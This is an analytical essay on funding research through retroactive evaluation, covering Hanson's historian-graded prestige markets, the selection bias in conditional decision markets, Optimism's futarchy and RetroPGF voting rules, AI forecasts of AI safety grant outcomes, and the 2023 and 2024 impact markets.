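Suppose a market takes bets on whether historians will say that a paper deserved more attention than it got. "Yes" and "no" contracts both start at 50 cents, and b is $100, so the patron can lose at most $69.31. Ana has read the paper and puts the chance of a yes at 60%. She buys 40.55 "yes" contracts for $22.31, which moves the price to 60 cents. She stops there because another contract would cost more than she thinks it is worth. She gains $18.23 if the historians say yes and loses her $22.31 if they say no. By her own estimate, the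 trade is worth 0.6 × $18.23 − 0.4 × $22.31, or about $2.01.

If Ben later finds strong evidence in the paper's favour and moves the price to 90 cents, he will earn $40.55 on a yes. Together, the two traders will then receive $58.78 from the patron, the same amount one trader would have earned by moving the price from 50 to 90 cents alone. The patron's bill depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between.

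The number of outcomes has to be finite. Gao and colleagues show that the patron's possible loss is unlimited when traders can bet on any point along a continuous scale. The operator could sort grades into ten bands, which would raise the maximum loss in this example to $230.

### What the historians decide

Historians might give every work top marks out of gratitude to the long-dead authors who fund their salaries. Hanson prevents this by giving the historians a fixed total to share out. When authors submit their works, the operator records how much attention each has received, using measures such as where it appeared and how often others cited it. The historians later redistribute the total according to how much attention each work should have had. If three papers received 70, 25 and 5 units, the historians might change this to 40, 20 and 40. They can raise the third only by taking 35 units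 from the other two. The fixed total also limits how much any contract can pay.

The historians judge works by their contribution to intellectual progress, so a group of works deserved more attention if that attention would probably have helped the world recognise valuable truths sooner. They use their own values to decide which truths are valuable, since Hanson thinks this is easier than reconstructing ours. In his version for scholars, the historians consider how influential a scholar should have been if others had chosen more fairly whom to listen to. Influence in the wrong direction might count against a scholar. An alignment paper that nobody read in 2026 could therefore score well if another team had to reinvent its method in 2031.

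But a fixed total can only measure how neglected a paper is relative to the others submitted. If every submitted paper has been unfairly ignored, the historians can still only share out the small amount of attention those papers received, so the authors will be told that, on average, they got what they deserved. This is a problem because the scheme's customers are people who feel ignored. The operator could fix it by adding a random sample of famous works, which the historians could mark down.

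A similar problem arises when historians audit related works together to save money. If a batch contains only alignment papers and has a fixed total of attention to divide, the historians can move attention from one paper to another but cannot conclude that the whole field deserved more. Hanson hopes the prices will reveal whole topics and disciplines that the world neglects, which requires comparisons across fields.

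### Would anyone trade on an obscure paper?

*Prediction Markets for Science*, a critique of such proposals, argues that science markets will probably perform much worse than election markets. Obscure papers are difficult even with a subsidy. At most $10 of the $20 that an author pays subsidises the market. The operator refunds trades on the 99% of works that are not audited, so it could pool the subsidies and afford to lose up to $1,000 on each audited work, ignoring interest. A trader who, like Ana, correctly moves a price from 50 to 60 cents would then have to put up about $322 and could expect to gain $29 if the work is audited. Since the chance of an audit is 1%, the expected gain is 29 cents. That is too little for any expert to read a paper, even before counting the cost of tying up money for decades.

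Authors could make the trading more rewarding by betting on their own work. In *More Academic Prestige Futures*, Hanson expects them to do this to raise its price, and expects sceptics to profit by betting against them. This would draw informed traders to authors who are overconfident and willing to lose money, but it would do little for authors with no money to bet.

Traders could also specialise in bundles, such as all the graduates of one university or all the papers on one topic. This takes less work than reading each paper, but the price of an obscure work might then mostly reflect its author's university and its journal, which are the signals Hanson wants to improve on. A reader of *More Academic Prestige Futures* adds that scientists might use dubious methods to make their studies resemble highly priced ones. One reply was that the current system already has this problem.

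Cheap AI forecasters may help more. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of top human forecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks, and that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. An AI system might be able to read a paper and trade on it for less than 29 cents. But Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, and every market in Hanson's scheme is conditional on an audit.

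### Would historians side with the winners?

A reader of *Shoulda-Listened Futures* doubts that posterity would be fair to people who lost the argument in their own time. The reader asks whether an American who opposed independence from Britain in the late 1700s would get a fairer hearing today than they did then. The winners became national heroes whom historians grew up admiring. The reply was that although some biases last a very long time, most people expect others to fade, so posterity still offers a better chance than one's contemporaries.

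Which of them is right probably depends on the subject. No nation needed Wegener's critics to have been right, and evidence from the sea floor eventually settled the matter. Individual judges can also break with received opinion, even about a famous name. The LessWrong review *book review to explain the world* compares Hanson's historians to Steven Weinberg, a physicist who graded past scientists in a book. Weinberg thought that Descartes contributed little of value to science, though he did contribute to mathematics. But traders can hardly price in a verdict that depends on which judge gives it. Knowing how things turned out may also bias a judge.

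Hanson proposes two safeguards. Several groups of historians, working independently and by different methods, would grade each work, and the median grade would count. Later historians would then re-examine some of the verdicts. Each judge would have perhaps a one-in-three chance of being checked, with money and reputation depending on the outcome. These checks discourage laziness and private favouritism. They do less to prevent a bias that the next generation shares, because a judge who expects the bias to persist does best by going along with it.

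Another way to choose historians is to test them on facts. *Predicting The Past* (2026) proposes that historians predict what happened where the record has gaps, and that others check the predictions when new documents turn up. A good score would show that a historian reasons well about missing evidence, but no document can show how much attention a paper should have received.

### The test that needs no market

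Hanson suggests first giving today's historians the same task for old works. Separate teams would redistribute attention among papers from a century or two ago, and the organisers would compare the results. *How To Fund Prestige Science* proposes a random sample of scientific work between 30 and 300 years old, to find out how the rankings vary with age, subject and effort. *Shoulda-Listened Futures* suggests repeating the exercise after a decade or two to see whether opinions drift. As early as 1990, Hanson wanted historians to take random scientific questions from past centuries and check how many had been settled.

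No one appears to have publicly reported running the ranking pilot. *Reforming Academic Incentives* still lists finding a way to rate past progress as a test the project has to pass, and describes the whole idea as "more worth trying than known to work."

The pilot could show how accurate the prices could become at best. Suppose the rankings of any two teams have a correlation of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Under standard assumptions about measurement error, even a perfect forecast of the average ranking across such teams would have a correlation of only 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with any single team's ranking. Averaging the rankings of five teams would raise this to about 0.79, at five times the cost. If teams barely agreed, the historians' grades would be mostly noise and a market would have little to predict.

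Close agreement between teams would be encouraging, but it could reflect shared loyalties if they learned from the same textbooks. The organisers could check for this by hiding authors' names and later reputations from some teams wherever possible. They could also recruit historians from countries that remember the disputes differently.

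## Can conditional forecasts tell a funder which research to back?

Hanson's markets on scholars and papers grade work that already exists, but a funder has to choose among projects that nobody has started, and needs to know how much difference its money would make. A *decision market* is meant to estimate this with a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each option. A research proposal would have two, both taking bets on the same later verdict, such as whether a panel in 2036 will call the project useful. Bets in the first market stand only if the funder backs the proposal, and bets in the second only if it doesn't. The operator refunds the bets in the market whose condition isn't met.

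If the market conditional on a grant trades at 35 cents and the market conditional on no grant trades at 15, the grant appears to add 20 percentage points to the chance of a good verdict. The funder compares these gaps across proposals and backs those with the largest, allowing for cost. A high price in the first market alone doesn't justify a grant, because the project might do just as well without one. Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 and soon began calling their use in government *futarchy*.

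### When the gap misleads

Suppose half of all proposals are good and succeed 40% of the time, while the other half are bad and succeed 10% of the time. A grant doesn't change these odds, perhaps because every team has another source of funds. The funder can tell good proposals from bad and backs only the good ones, but the traders can't tell them apart. They know that a bet on "success if funded" will stand only if the proposal is good, so they price it at 40 cents, and they price "success if not funded" at 10 cents. The gap between the two prices is then 30 cents for every proposal, even though a grant has no effect.

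The same bias can hide a real benefit. If a grant raises any project's chance of success by 10 percentage points but the funder backs only the weak teams, the prices will be 20 cents with a grant and 40 cents without, so grants will look harmful.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the blogger Dynomight compares conditional prices to observational statistics. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself reduces the risk only a little, if at all. Similarly, a conditional market estimates P(success | grant), the chance of success among projects that get the grant. The funder needs P(success | do(grant)), the chance that this project would succeed if the funder gave it the money.

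### Does it help to let the market decide?

Dynomight argues that prices would stay biased even if the funder promised to follow them, so that its private opinions no longer affected which bets stand. Suppose coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads, while coin B always lands on the same side, and traders think there is a 59% chance that side is heads. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. A trader who expects to learn the truth about B before the market closes should pay far more than 59 cents for it, because if B turns out to always land tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. B therefore costs more than A, even though A is more likely to land heads.

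Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts cannot fix this as long as the market cancels bets when the final price is too low. Two traders may agree about what will happen if the bets stand but disagree about what will happen if they are cancelled. They will pay the same price, so a funder cannot tell from the price which of them thinks better of the project.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in the coin example are badly biased, but argues that this happens only when traders set a price before new information comes out and someone decides after it. He says he has warned about this since 1999. Bolton Bailey ran the coin markets with real bettors, who priced B far above A until he revealed the nature of B a day before the close. The prices were right by the close, and a funder only needs them to be right when it decides.

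In a variant of the example, nobody knows when the market will close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market, a 2 reveals which kind of coin B is, and any other number does nothing. The close and the reveal are equally likely to come first. If the market closes first, the organiser flips B, but if the reveal comes first, the organiser flips B only if it is the heads coin. The organiser therefore flips B in 79.5% of all cases and gets heads from it in 59% of all cases, so a contract on B is worth 59 ÷ 79.5, or 74 cents. Even if B had only a 43% chance of being the heads coin, its contract would sell for slightly more than A's. A funder who followed the prices would then choose B and, if the market closed first, have a 17-percentage-point lower chance of heads than with A.

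Hanson agrees that acting on such prices would be a mistake. He would hold a separate market just before each possible decision date, with "wait" as a third option. He would also allow trading by people who know what the decision-maker knows, and announce the timing of a decision shortly before making it.

A commenter on Dynomight's post adds that the bias is strongest for options that look unlikely to win, because buyers expect a refund. A buyer whose own purchase would push an option into first place can't expect one, which helps limit overpricing near the decision. But in the variant where the market closes at an unpredictable time, the overpriced coin is already in the lead.

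So the two mostly agree about the mathematics but disagree about how often a real organisation can stop new information from arriving between the last trade and the decision. A grant committee could finish its interviews, let its members trade, close the market and decide within the hour. But references are often confidential, and members may not want to bet on applicants they are judging. Where a funder can't arrange this, Dynomight's advice is sensible. They want more conditional markets, but would treat the prices sceptically, as one piece of evidence.

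### Why an expert might lie

Traders may have a reason to mislead the funder even if no new information arrives. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The markets give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%.

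If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the correction to A's price is void. If the expert also pushes B's price down to 69%, the manager hires A, the worse developer. With the market maker from the previous section and b at $100, the expert can then expect to earn $2.16 for correcting A's price and loses no money on the lie about B.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can prevent this if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any decision rule that gives some option no chance of being chosen. Nobody can check a forecast about an option that never happens, so the payments can't favour an honest forecast over a false one. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's work when it describes making decisions by market as a hard problem in general.

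Honest forecasts become possible if every option has some chance, however small. The operator then divides each score by that chance:

payment = ordinary score ÷ probability of taking the option

Suppose the manager hires the favourite 95% of the time and the other developer 5% of the time. Forecasts about the other developer count only one time in twenty, but with twenty times the weight. On average, the expert now earns $2.16 for correcting A's price whichever developer is the favourite, and loses $3.07 by lying about B.

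The manager's average payment to experts stays the same, but the largest possible loss grows. If a market opens at 50%, the manager can normally lose at most $69 on it. This rises to $1,386 for an option with a 5% chance of being chosen and $6,931 for one with a 1% chance. The manager also has to hire the less promising developer if the random draw selects them. The guarantee covers only a single forecast, so an expert who trades repeatedly may still gain by misleading others first. It also assumes that nobody has an outside stake in the decision, which grant applicants do.

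Randomness can also remove the selection problem. In the example with good and bad proposals, the funder could decide 5% of cases by lottery and refund all bets on the rest. Half of the proposals the lottery funded and half of those it rejected would be good, so both prices would be 25 cents and the gap would correctly be zero. This works for the same reason as Hanson's random audits and has the same drawback. Because most bets are refunded, traders earn little from what they know unless the operator raises the stakes.

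A funder with one trusted adviser may not need a lottery. Othman and Sandholm found that a decision-maker can pay a single expert in a way that gets the expert to reveal the best option honestly, and Chen, Ruberry and Shnayder study a method that asks one expert for a recommendation. But the funder then can't learn from people it has never heard of, which is a large part of the case for a market.

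### Grants chosen by market

In spring 2025 Optimism let a market choose who would receive five grants of 100,000 OP, its own token. It gave forecasters play money, with more for those with a record in its governance, and promised real tokens to the most accurate. The forecasters estimated how much each project's deposits on a group of linked blockchains would grow over 84 days if the project received a grant. The five projects with the highest estimates won. Optimism's Grants Council separately chose five projects from the same list of 22.

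According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Two projects were in both the market's top five and the council's. The market's five grew by about $32.5 million more in total than the council's, mainly because they included Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point. The market's five included the two best performers and the worst one.

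The estimates were far too high. Forecasters predicted growth of about $239 million for the five winners, and a commenter put the actual figure at about $31 million. The favourite, Rocket Pool, was forecast to gain $59 million but stayed at zero. Optimism suggests that the forecasts were inflated partly because traders used play money and had no real money at risk, and that some traders were probably trying to influence which projects got grants.

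Council members also disputed the comparison. One said they had received little more than names on a spreadsheet and had left some votes blank. Optimism replied that it had advised the council to collect applications as usual. In the discussion of Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, another critic argued that growth in deposits is a poor measure of a grant. The council had marked Balancer & Beets down for using its tokens inefficiently, but the project still counted as a success for the market.

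A more basic problem is that nobody forecast what the projects would do without a grant, as a full decision market requires, so the contest favoured projects that were likely to grow anyway. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and below the cut-off, where fifth and sixth place had almost identical forecasts. The grants appeared to increase deposits, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for each project's earlier growth. With five funded projects and 17 unfunded ones, the analysis can't rule out a real effect, but the result is what one would expect if the market had mostly picked projects that were already doing well.

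Optimism does not appear to have published a second contest. The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, ran a version with real money in July 2025. *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer, 2025) explains that traders forecast which of four lending services would attract the most deposits, and the favourite would receive $100,000. *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (Walsh, 2025) reports that deposits with the winner, Morpho, later averaged about $207 million over 30 days. But the foundation had also committed $250,000 to a separate campaign to promote lending through Morpho, so the effect of the $100,000 is unknown. Total trading was $70,000, less than the grant. With so little trading, an applicant can lose money on bets that raise its own price and still profit overall if it wins the grant.

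Use of decision markets has grown since then. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, published by the investment firm Galaxy in October 2026, counts $50.5 million controlled by these markets in 22 decentralised autonomous organisations. This is evidence of demand for the markets, but it doesn't show whether they lead to good decisions.

Only one of these trials forecast a later judge's decisions. Filecoin, a cryptocurrency project for storing data, ran markets on which projects would finish in the top and bottom tenth of a retroactive funding round. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* reports that the top-tenth markets gave a clear forecast for only four projects, and that two of those forecasts were correct. Many prices did not move even after the results came out, when anyone could have made a virtual profit by correcting them.

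### AI forecasts for AI safety grants

An AI forecaster doesn't need a profit incentive. In July 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch used one to assess 18 AI safety proposals, each at three levels of funding. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*. A staff member's post, *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, discusses the selection problem, which arises because a donor's decision to give is itself a sign that the project is promising. The company therefore told the forecaster to estimate what the donation would cause. The forecast for no donation allows for the possibility that other donors will fund the project instead.

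Every forecast asked whether a named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented step based on the project's new work by the end of 2028. The exact test differed from project to project:

| Proposal | Test | Request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full request | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 members of non-US G7 parliaments or the European Parliament sign its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 points |
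| Understanding Trust | Two safety organisations or researchers adopt its theoretical work | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 points |
| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or government institutes document use of its tools in official evaluations | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 points |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety organisations or researchers adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 points |
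| Forethought | Two official policy documents cite its new research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 9 points |
| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety organisations or researchers use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 points |

In most cases the wording of the test seems to have mattered more than the quality of the research. In the reasoning FutureSearch published, the forecaster repeatedly names strict criteria as the main obstacle. Many organisations already use Transluce's tools privately, but the test requires two of them to name the tools in an official evaluation. Forethought advises staff at leading AI companies, but official documents seldom credit outside researchers. The AI Futures Project's best-known report, *AI 2027*, came out before the cut-off of August 2026, so new government citations of it would not count.

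The estimates depend heavily on how many documents the question requires, as a rough calculation shows. If suitable citations of Forethought's work appear independently and at a steady rate, a 12% chance of at least two implies a 45% chance of at least one. Requiring one document instead of two would therefore nearly quadruple the first estimate, even if the research stayed the same. It would raise the estimate with full funding from 21% to 57%.

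Timaeus is an exception. It had merged into a large new non-profit, so the forecaster expected another donation to make little difference. A donor who had read only the old funding page could have missed the merger.

FutureSearch points out that the gaps are not a ranking of where to give, because the outcomes and the requests differ so much. ControlAI gains 3 points per $100,000 and AI Safety Camp gains 20, but 250 signatures and two adopted outputs may not be equally valuable. FutureSearch chose adoption because impact is hard to measure and people disagree about it, although adoption is a poor test of alignment research that may matter only for much more capable systems. Klett says that no definite event can settle more fundamental questions, such as whether AI models seek reward or fitness.

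The forecasts also depend on the forecaster. When FutureSearch gave the same task to Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, it put the chance for one proposal, from the GPAI Policy Lab, at 28% with no donation. FutureSearch's own system had put it at 11%. This 17-point difference is larger than the 16 points that full funding was forecast to add. FutureSearch says its system beats such agents on thousands of other questions, but these forecasts will not resolve until the end of 2028.

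Even then, nobody will be able to check the gap for any single proposal, because it will have received only one level of funding. A funder could check the average gap by choosing among similar proposals by lottery. Across FutureSearch's 18 proposals, full funding raises the average chance of success from 33% to 47%. The lottery would need nearly 200 funded proposals and as many unfunded ones to detect a difference of that size reliably.

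## What happened when retroactive funding was tried?

Nobody can check FutureSearch's forecasts until the end of 2028, but other funders have been judging and paying for finished projects for several years. Most of the evidence comes from Optimism and from much smaller impact markets run by Scott Alexander's blog and the funding platform Manifund. Optimism has paid for past work on a large scale, which shows how well a big group of judges can agree on what that work was worth. The impact markets also show whether investors will fund projects upfront.

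### Optimism's first three rounds

Optimism rewards work that helps its own network or Ethereum, on which the network depends. In each round, a group of judges, whom Optimism calls badgeholders, divides a fixed sum among projects. The rounds grew quickly:

| Round | Judges | Projects paid | Total | How votes became awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | 22 | 58 | $1 million | Quadratic voting |
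| 2 (2023) | 69 | 195 | 10 million OP | Mean vote |
| 3 (2023–24) | 145 | 501 | 30 million OP | Median vote, if at least 17 judges voted for the project |

After round 2, Optimism noticed that many recipients were surprised to be paid. This was a bad sign for the scheme, because an unexpected reward can't have persuaded anyone to do the work or finance it. The organisers wanted the expectation of later payment to lead people to invest in useful projects, and they concluded that this cycle had not yet started.

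By round 3, many people expected money, though many of them had done little to earn it. *RetroPGF 3* (Cuesta Cañada, 2024) reports 1,594 applications, of which reviewers excluded 967 as spam or for breaking the rules. Applications had opened soon after Optimism gave away tokens, and the giveaway had attracted people who collect free tokens. Submitting an application took almost no effort, but the judges had to spend time on each one.

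More than 600 applications remained. The median judge spent 16 hours on the round, or about 90 seconds per application if they looked at all of them. Judges chose which applications to vote on, and some voted mainly for projects they already knew and liked. A project needed votes from 17 judges to receive any funding, so applicants lobbied the judges. In a small and unrepresentative poll, judges reported receiving more than 15 private messages each. Several participants complained that the round had become a popularity contest.

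### Did the judges agree about the past?

Optimism's judges disagreed about what they were supposed to measure, although Optimism had expected hindsight to make agreement easier. They knew more than a grant committee would have known beforehand, since the software existed and people were using it. After round 2, one judge complained that everyone had their own criteria. Some sorted contributions into large, medium and small, and some asked whether a project was specific to Optimism. In round 3 the organisers provided a manual and a framework for evaluating impact, but judges still reported confusion about what "impact" meant.

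Optimism's principle is that a project's profit should equal its impact, so a project that has already earned a lot should receive less. Some judges thought this ruled out start-ups backed by venture capitalists, while others thought the backing was irrelevant. The application form did not ask about it. Other judges argued over whether software had to be open source to deserve a reward. More data on how many people used a program would not have settled either argument.

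Applicants in round 2 tended to describe what they hoped to achieve, and judges discussed whether to count expected future benefits. In an informal Twitter poll, most respondents said that retroactive funding should give some weight to future value. Counting future value is reasonable if a tool's main benefits are still to come, but it requires judges to make the kind of forecasts that retroactive funding was meant to avoid.

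The awards were also much more equal than the organisers thought the differences in impact justified. In round 3 a project in the top 1% received about 300,000 OP and the median project about 45,000. Disagreement among the judges could produce this result on its own. Suppose three judges divide their votes among three projects, and each gives 80% to a different favourite and 10% to each of the others. Both the mean and the median then give every project a third of the money, although no judge thinks the projects are equally good. Overwork could have the same effect, as some judges admitted to spreading small amounts over many projects they had barely examined. The projects may also have been similar in value.

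The organisers had other complaints about round 3. The 30 largest awards went almost entirely to projects that serve Ethereum in general. Optimism earns fees when people use applications on its network, but the 20% of projects that generated the most fees received only 5% of the rewards. These results show that the organisation paying for the work and the judges it had chosen wanted different things. They don't prove that the judges were wrong, since Optimism could not run without Ethereum, and fees are only one measure of value.

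Small teams also did better per person. The largest award, 660,000 OP, went to Protocol Guild, a group of more than 100 people who maintain Ethereum's core software, or about 6,000 OP per member. The 112 people who applied as individuals received about 15,000 OP each on average. If 100 members of the guild had applied separately and received the same average, they would have collected about 1.5 million OP. A research reward scheme with the same flaw would encourage people to split one good paper into several.

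Dividing credit within a project was no easier. In round 2 Optimism's foundation nominated a list of contributors to EIP-4844, an Ethereum upgrade that makes networks like Optimism cheaper to run, and proposed how much of the reward each should get. Optimism's own engineers had worked closely on the upgrade, yet the list left people out. The promise of later payment was also starting to affect people's choices, in a direction that worried some of those who knew the work best. One Ethereum developer wondered whether to choose future tasks according to what Optimism might reward, and another feared that the payments would favour visible, popular work.

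### How much depends on the voting rule?

When judges disagree, the rule for combining their votes affects who gets paid. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules that Optimism has used. In one example, three judges each divide ten tokens between projects A and B, voting 9–1, 5–5 and 4–6. The mean rule from round 2 gives A 60% of the money. Quadratic voting, the rule from round 1, adds up the square roots of the votes. This reduces the influence of the first judge's strong preference, and A gets 56%. The median vote for each project is 5, so a simple median rule gives A 50%.

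In round 3, Optimism took the median of each project's votes, counting only judges who gave it something. Suppose two judges each give everything to A and a third gives everything to B. Under the mean rule, B gets a third of the money. Under the round 3 rule with no minimum number of votes, B gets half, because its median vote is the same as A's. If a project needs votes from at least two judges, B gets nothing.

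Each rule also rewards a different kind of dishonest voting. Under the mean rule, a judge can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one judge wants to split the money 75–25 between A and B, and another votes 0–100. If the first judge votes honestly, the result is 37.5–62.5. By voting 100–0 instead, the first judge can move the result to 50–50, which is closer to what they want.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* that quadratic voting rewards pairs of judges who trade votes. A judge who puts all 100 tokens on a favourite project adds √100, or 10, to its score. If two judges with different favourites each put 50 tokens on each project, both projects gain 2 × √50, or about 14.1, which is 41% more than if each judge had backed only their own favourite. Yu and colleagues suggest changing the judges often, since a judge has less reason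 to keep such a bargain with someone they will not meet again. But a funder that needs rare expertise may have few judges to rotate.

The rule in round 3 let judges hurt a project by giving it a tiny amount. If five judges give a project 10, 10, 80, 80 and 80 tokens, the median is 80. If two opponents then give it one token each, the median of the seven votes is 10. The minimum number of votes didn't prevent this, and the opponents' votes counted towards it.

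Yu and colleagues also simulated attacks on 10,000 rounds, each with 133 judges and 374 projects, and concluded that quadratic voting was by far the safest rule. When projects colluded, their measure of distortion was around 9,200 for the mean and median rules but only about 0.25 for quadratic voting. This comparison is probably misleading, because the gap seems to come mostly from how they modelled the attacks. In their formulas for attacks on the mean and median, everyone outside the colluding group gives each project only a token amount, whereas in the formula for quadratic voting the other judges vote normally. A score of 9,200 is roughly what their measure would give if four of the 374 projects took the entire budget. Their results for colluding judges are less extreme, with distortion of 0.4 to 0.5 for the mean, 0.04 to 0.07 for the median and under 0.02 for quadratic voting.

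Briman and colleagues recommend a different rule, majoritarian phantoms. It adds imaginary votes to the real ones before taking each project's median, and adjusts the imaginary votes until the awards add up to the budget. With more than two projects, a judge can't bring the result closer to their own preferences by voting dishonestly. The paper simulated bribery using votes from round 4, in which 108 judges divided 8 million OP among 229 projects. In these simulations, bribing judges to change the result cost more under this rule than under Optimism's earlier rules.

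They also tested how well each rule recovers the "ground truth". The new rule came third, behind quadratic voting and the mean, though the differences were mostly small. But this "ground truth" was a set of opinions, and each simulated judge's ballot was half those shared opinions and half random variation. The test therefore measures how well a rule recovers the judges' common view, which could be wrong. For example, a rule that does well on this test would still undervalue an obscure alignment paper if most judges underrated it.

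Neither paper recalculates the awards for a whole real round under a different rule, so the examples show that awards can depend heavily on the rule, but not how many tokens the choice moved in practice. Briman and colleagues report that judges' votes in round 4 varied clearly, so the choice of rule could have affected the awards.

### The move to metrics

The organisers' main conclusion from round 3 was that people could not accurately judge hundreds of projects one by one. Applicants had supplied their own figures, which were often flattering and impossible to compare across projects. Cuesta Cañada suggests that judges instead decide which kinds of impact matter and let data determine the awards. A group called Open Source Observer had already shown how to do this for some software, with standard measures of a project's code and its use on the network over a fixed period. Judges could then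 vote on the weight of each measure and check the resulting formula.

Optimism has since experimented with this approach. Briman and colleagues expect it to reduce the judges' workload and perhaps the scope for manipulation, but they did not test whether it does. By 2025, according to their paper, Optimism had distributed more than $100 million in four rounds and set aside another $1.3 billion for later ones.

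Metrics make projects comparable by narrowing the question judges have to answer. They work best for software that leaves a public record each time someone uses it, and round 3 made the most progress on metrics in these areas. Judges still have to agree on which measures matter, but they can do so once for all projects. Alignment research leaves fewer useful records. A funder could count citations or downloads, but these show how much attention a method gets now, which deferred evaluation is supposed to improve on. Researchers who know the formula also have a reason to pursue the numbers in it.

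### The 2023 impact market

Optimism pays projects directly, and its early recipients mostly had to support themselves until they were paid. In March 2023 Alexander and the prediction-market company Manifold tried to solve this problem by inviting investors to finance forecasting-related projects upfront. They promised to spend between $20,000 and $40,000 on the projects that succeeded. Six months later, five judges, including Alexander, valued the results, and their median valuation set the price of each certificate. Alexander describes what happened on Astral Codex Ten.

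Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. The judges thought the work was worth between $21,125 and $31,125, and Alexander and Manifold ended up spending about $31,000. Part of that went to founders who had kept shares in their own projects, so investors as a group lost money. This was predictable, because the prices they paid implied that the projects were worth $45,000 in total, more than the buyers had said they would spend. Some investors may have just wanted to support the projects. That would help the founders but make the prices less useful as forecasts, because a high price might only show that an investor was generous.

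At the judges' median values, only one project made a profit. Max Morawski had sold an investor all of his project, which was to run workshops on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland, for $300. He expected about ten students and got 60. The judges valued the project at $7,500, so the investor got back 25 times his money. The rules entitled Morawski to nothing because he had sold the whole project so cheaply, but Alexander offered to discuss covering some of his other expenses.

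Alexander and Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, then raised their offers for two projects they particularly liked, a student forecasting tournament and a tool that helps people decide how much to bet. This brought the number of profitable projects to three. The tournament's largest investor turned $3,306 into $6,072, and investors in the betting tool turned $4,000 into $6,900. Two of the three profits therefore depended on the buyers changing their minds after the official valuation, and an investor who had correctly predicted the judges' valuations would have avoided both projects.

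Even the successful workshops were hard to value. The judges knew how many students had come, but the value depended on what those students would do over the following decades. Alexander's rough calculation assumed that Morawski would continue for three years and that about nine students would become committed to effective altruism, half of whom would have done so anyway. If one of the rest gave a tenth of their income to charity and another had a useful career, the project might be worth $100,000. He didn't trust this figure, partly because the same reasoning would make nearly all educational projects look far better than anything else. Most judges valued the project at between $5,000 and $10,000.

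The judges disagreed most about Devansh Mehta's project, an impact market for investigative journalism in India. The organisers had made Marcus Abramovitch a judge because he was Manifold's top-ranked forecaster. He valued the project at $50,000, more than twice what the other judges assigned to all 18 projects together. He thought that it would eventually be worth a great deal or nothing, and that the riskiest stage was over. The other four judges were confused by the project or doubted that it would work. The median valuation was $1,000.

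The project was unfinished, so the judges had to forecast its results, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander felt that they had failed Mehta and the idea of impact markets. He offered Mehta and the main investor a choice between the $1,000 and a later valuation, which would pay nothing if the project failed and up to $10,000 if it succeeded. If success would bring the full $10,000, waiting offered a higher expected payment to anyone who thought the chance of success was above 10%. The offer was consistent with paying for results, but waiting would leave the founder and the investor without money for longer. The cap also ruled out the $50,000 that Abramovitch thought the project was already worth.

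Investors also chose differently from the buyers. They spent the most, $8,000, on subsidies for prediction markets on Polymarket, a betting site. The founders delivered what they had promised, but the judges couldn't see what it added to the many markets already there. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a website that presents forecasts in the style of a newspaper, at its founder's valuation of $20,000, so he built it with his own money. The judges later valued it at $6,000, which would have made it one of the most valuable projects in the round. An ordinary grant committee could have offered him his costs without agreeing on a price for the whole project.

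Alexander gave the trial four out of ten. It ran without legal or technical disaster, and some good projects got money. But an impact market is meant to direct money to what the final buyers will value, and these buyers were unimpressed by many of the investors' choices. This is weak evidence about larger markets, since investors were competing for one small pool of money and projects had only six months to show results. But it shows that a promise of later payment isn't enough to make investors good at predicting what buyers will value.

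### The 2024 round and its missing verdict

Alexander wanted the next market, for projects that had missed out on his direct grants in 2024, to be more realistic. Five possible buyers agreed to consider the certificates a year later: the next round of his own grants, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and two funds that support animal welfare and the growth of the effective altruism movement. Together the five gave away between $5 million and $33 million a year, according to Manifund, so investors were no longer competing for a small fixed prize.

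But no buyer had to purchase anything. Alexander warned on Astral Codex Ten that most of the funds had narrow interests, so a project might have only one or two plausible buyers. He also refused to buy any certificate that he valued at less than half its starting price, to avoid many tiny transactions. An investor in a moderately disappointing project could therefore lose everything. To avoid breaking securities law, Manifund paid any proceeds as credit that investors could give only to other charities, so even a successful investor would earn no personal income.

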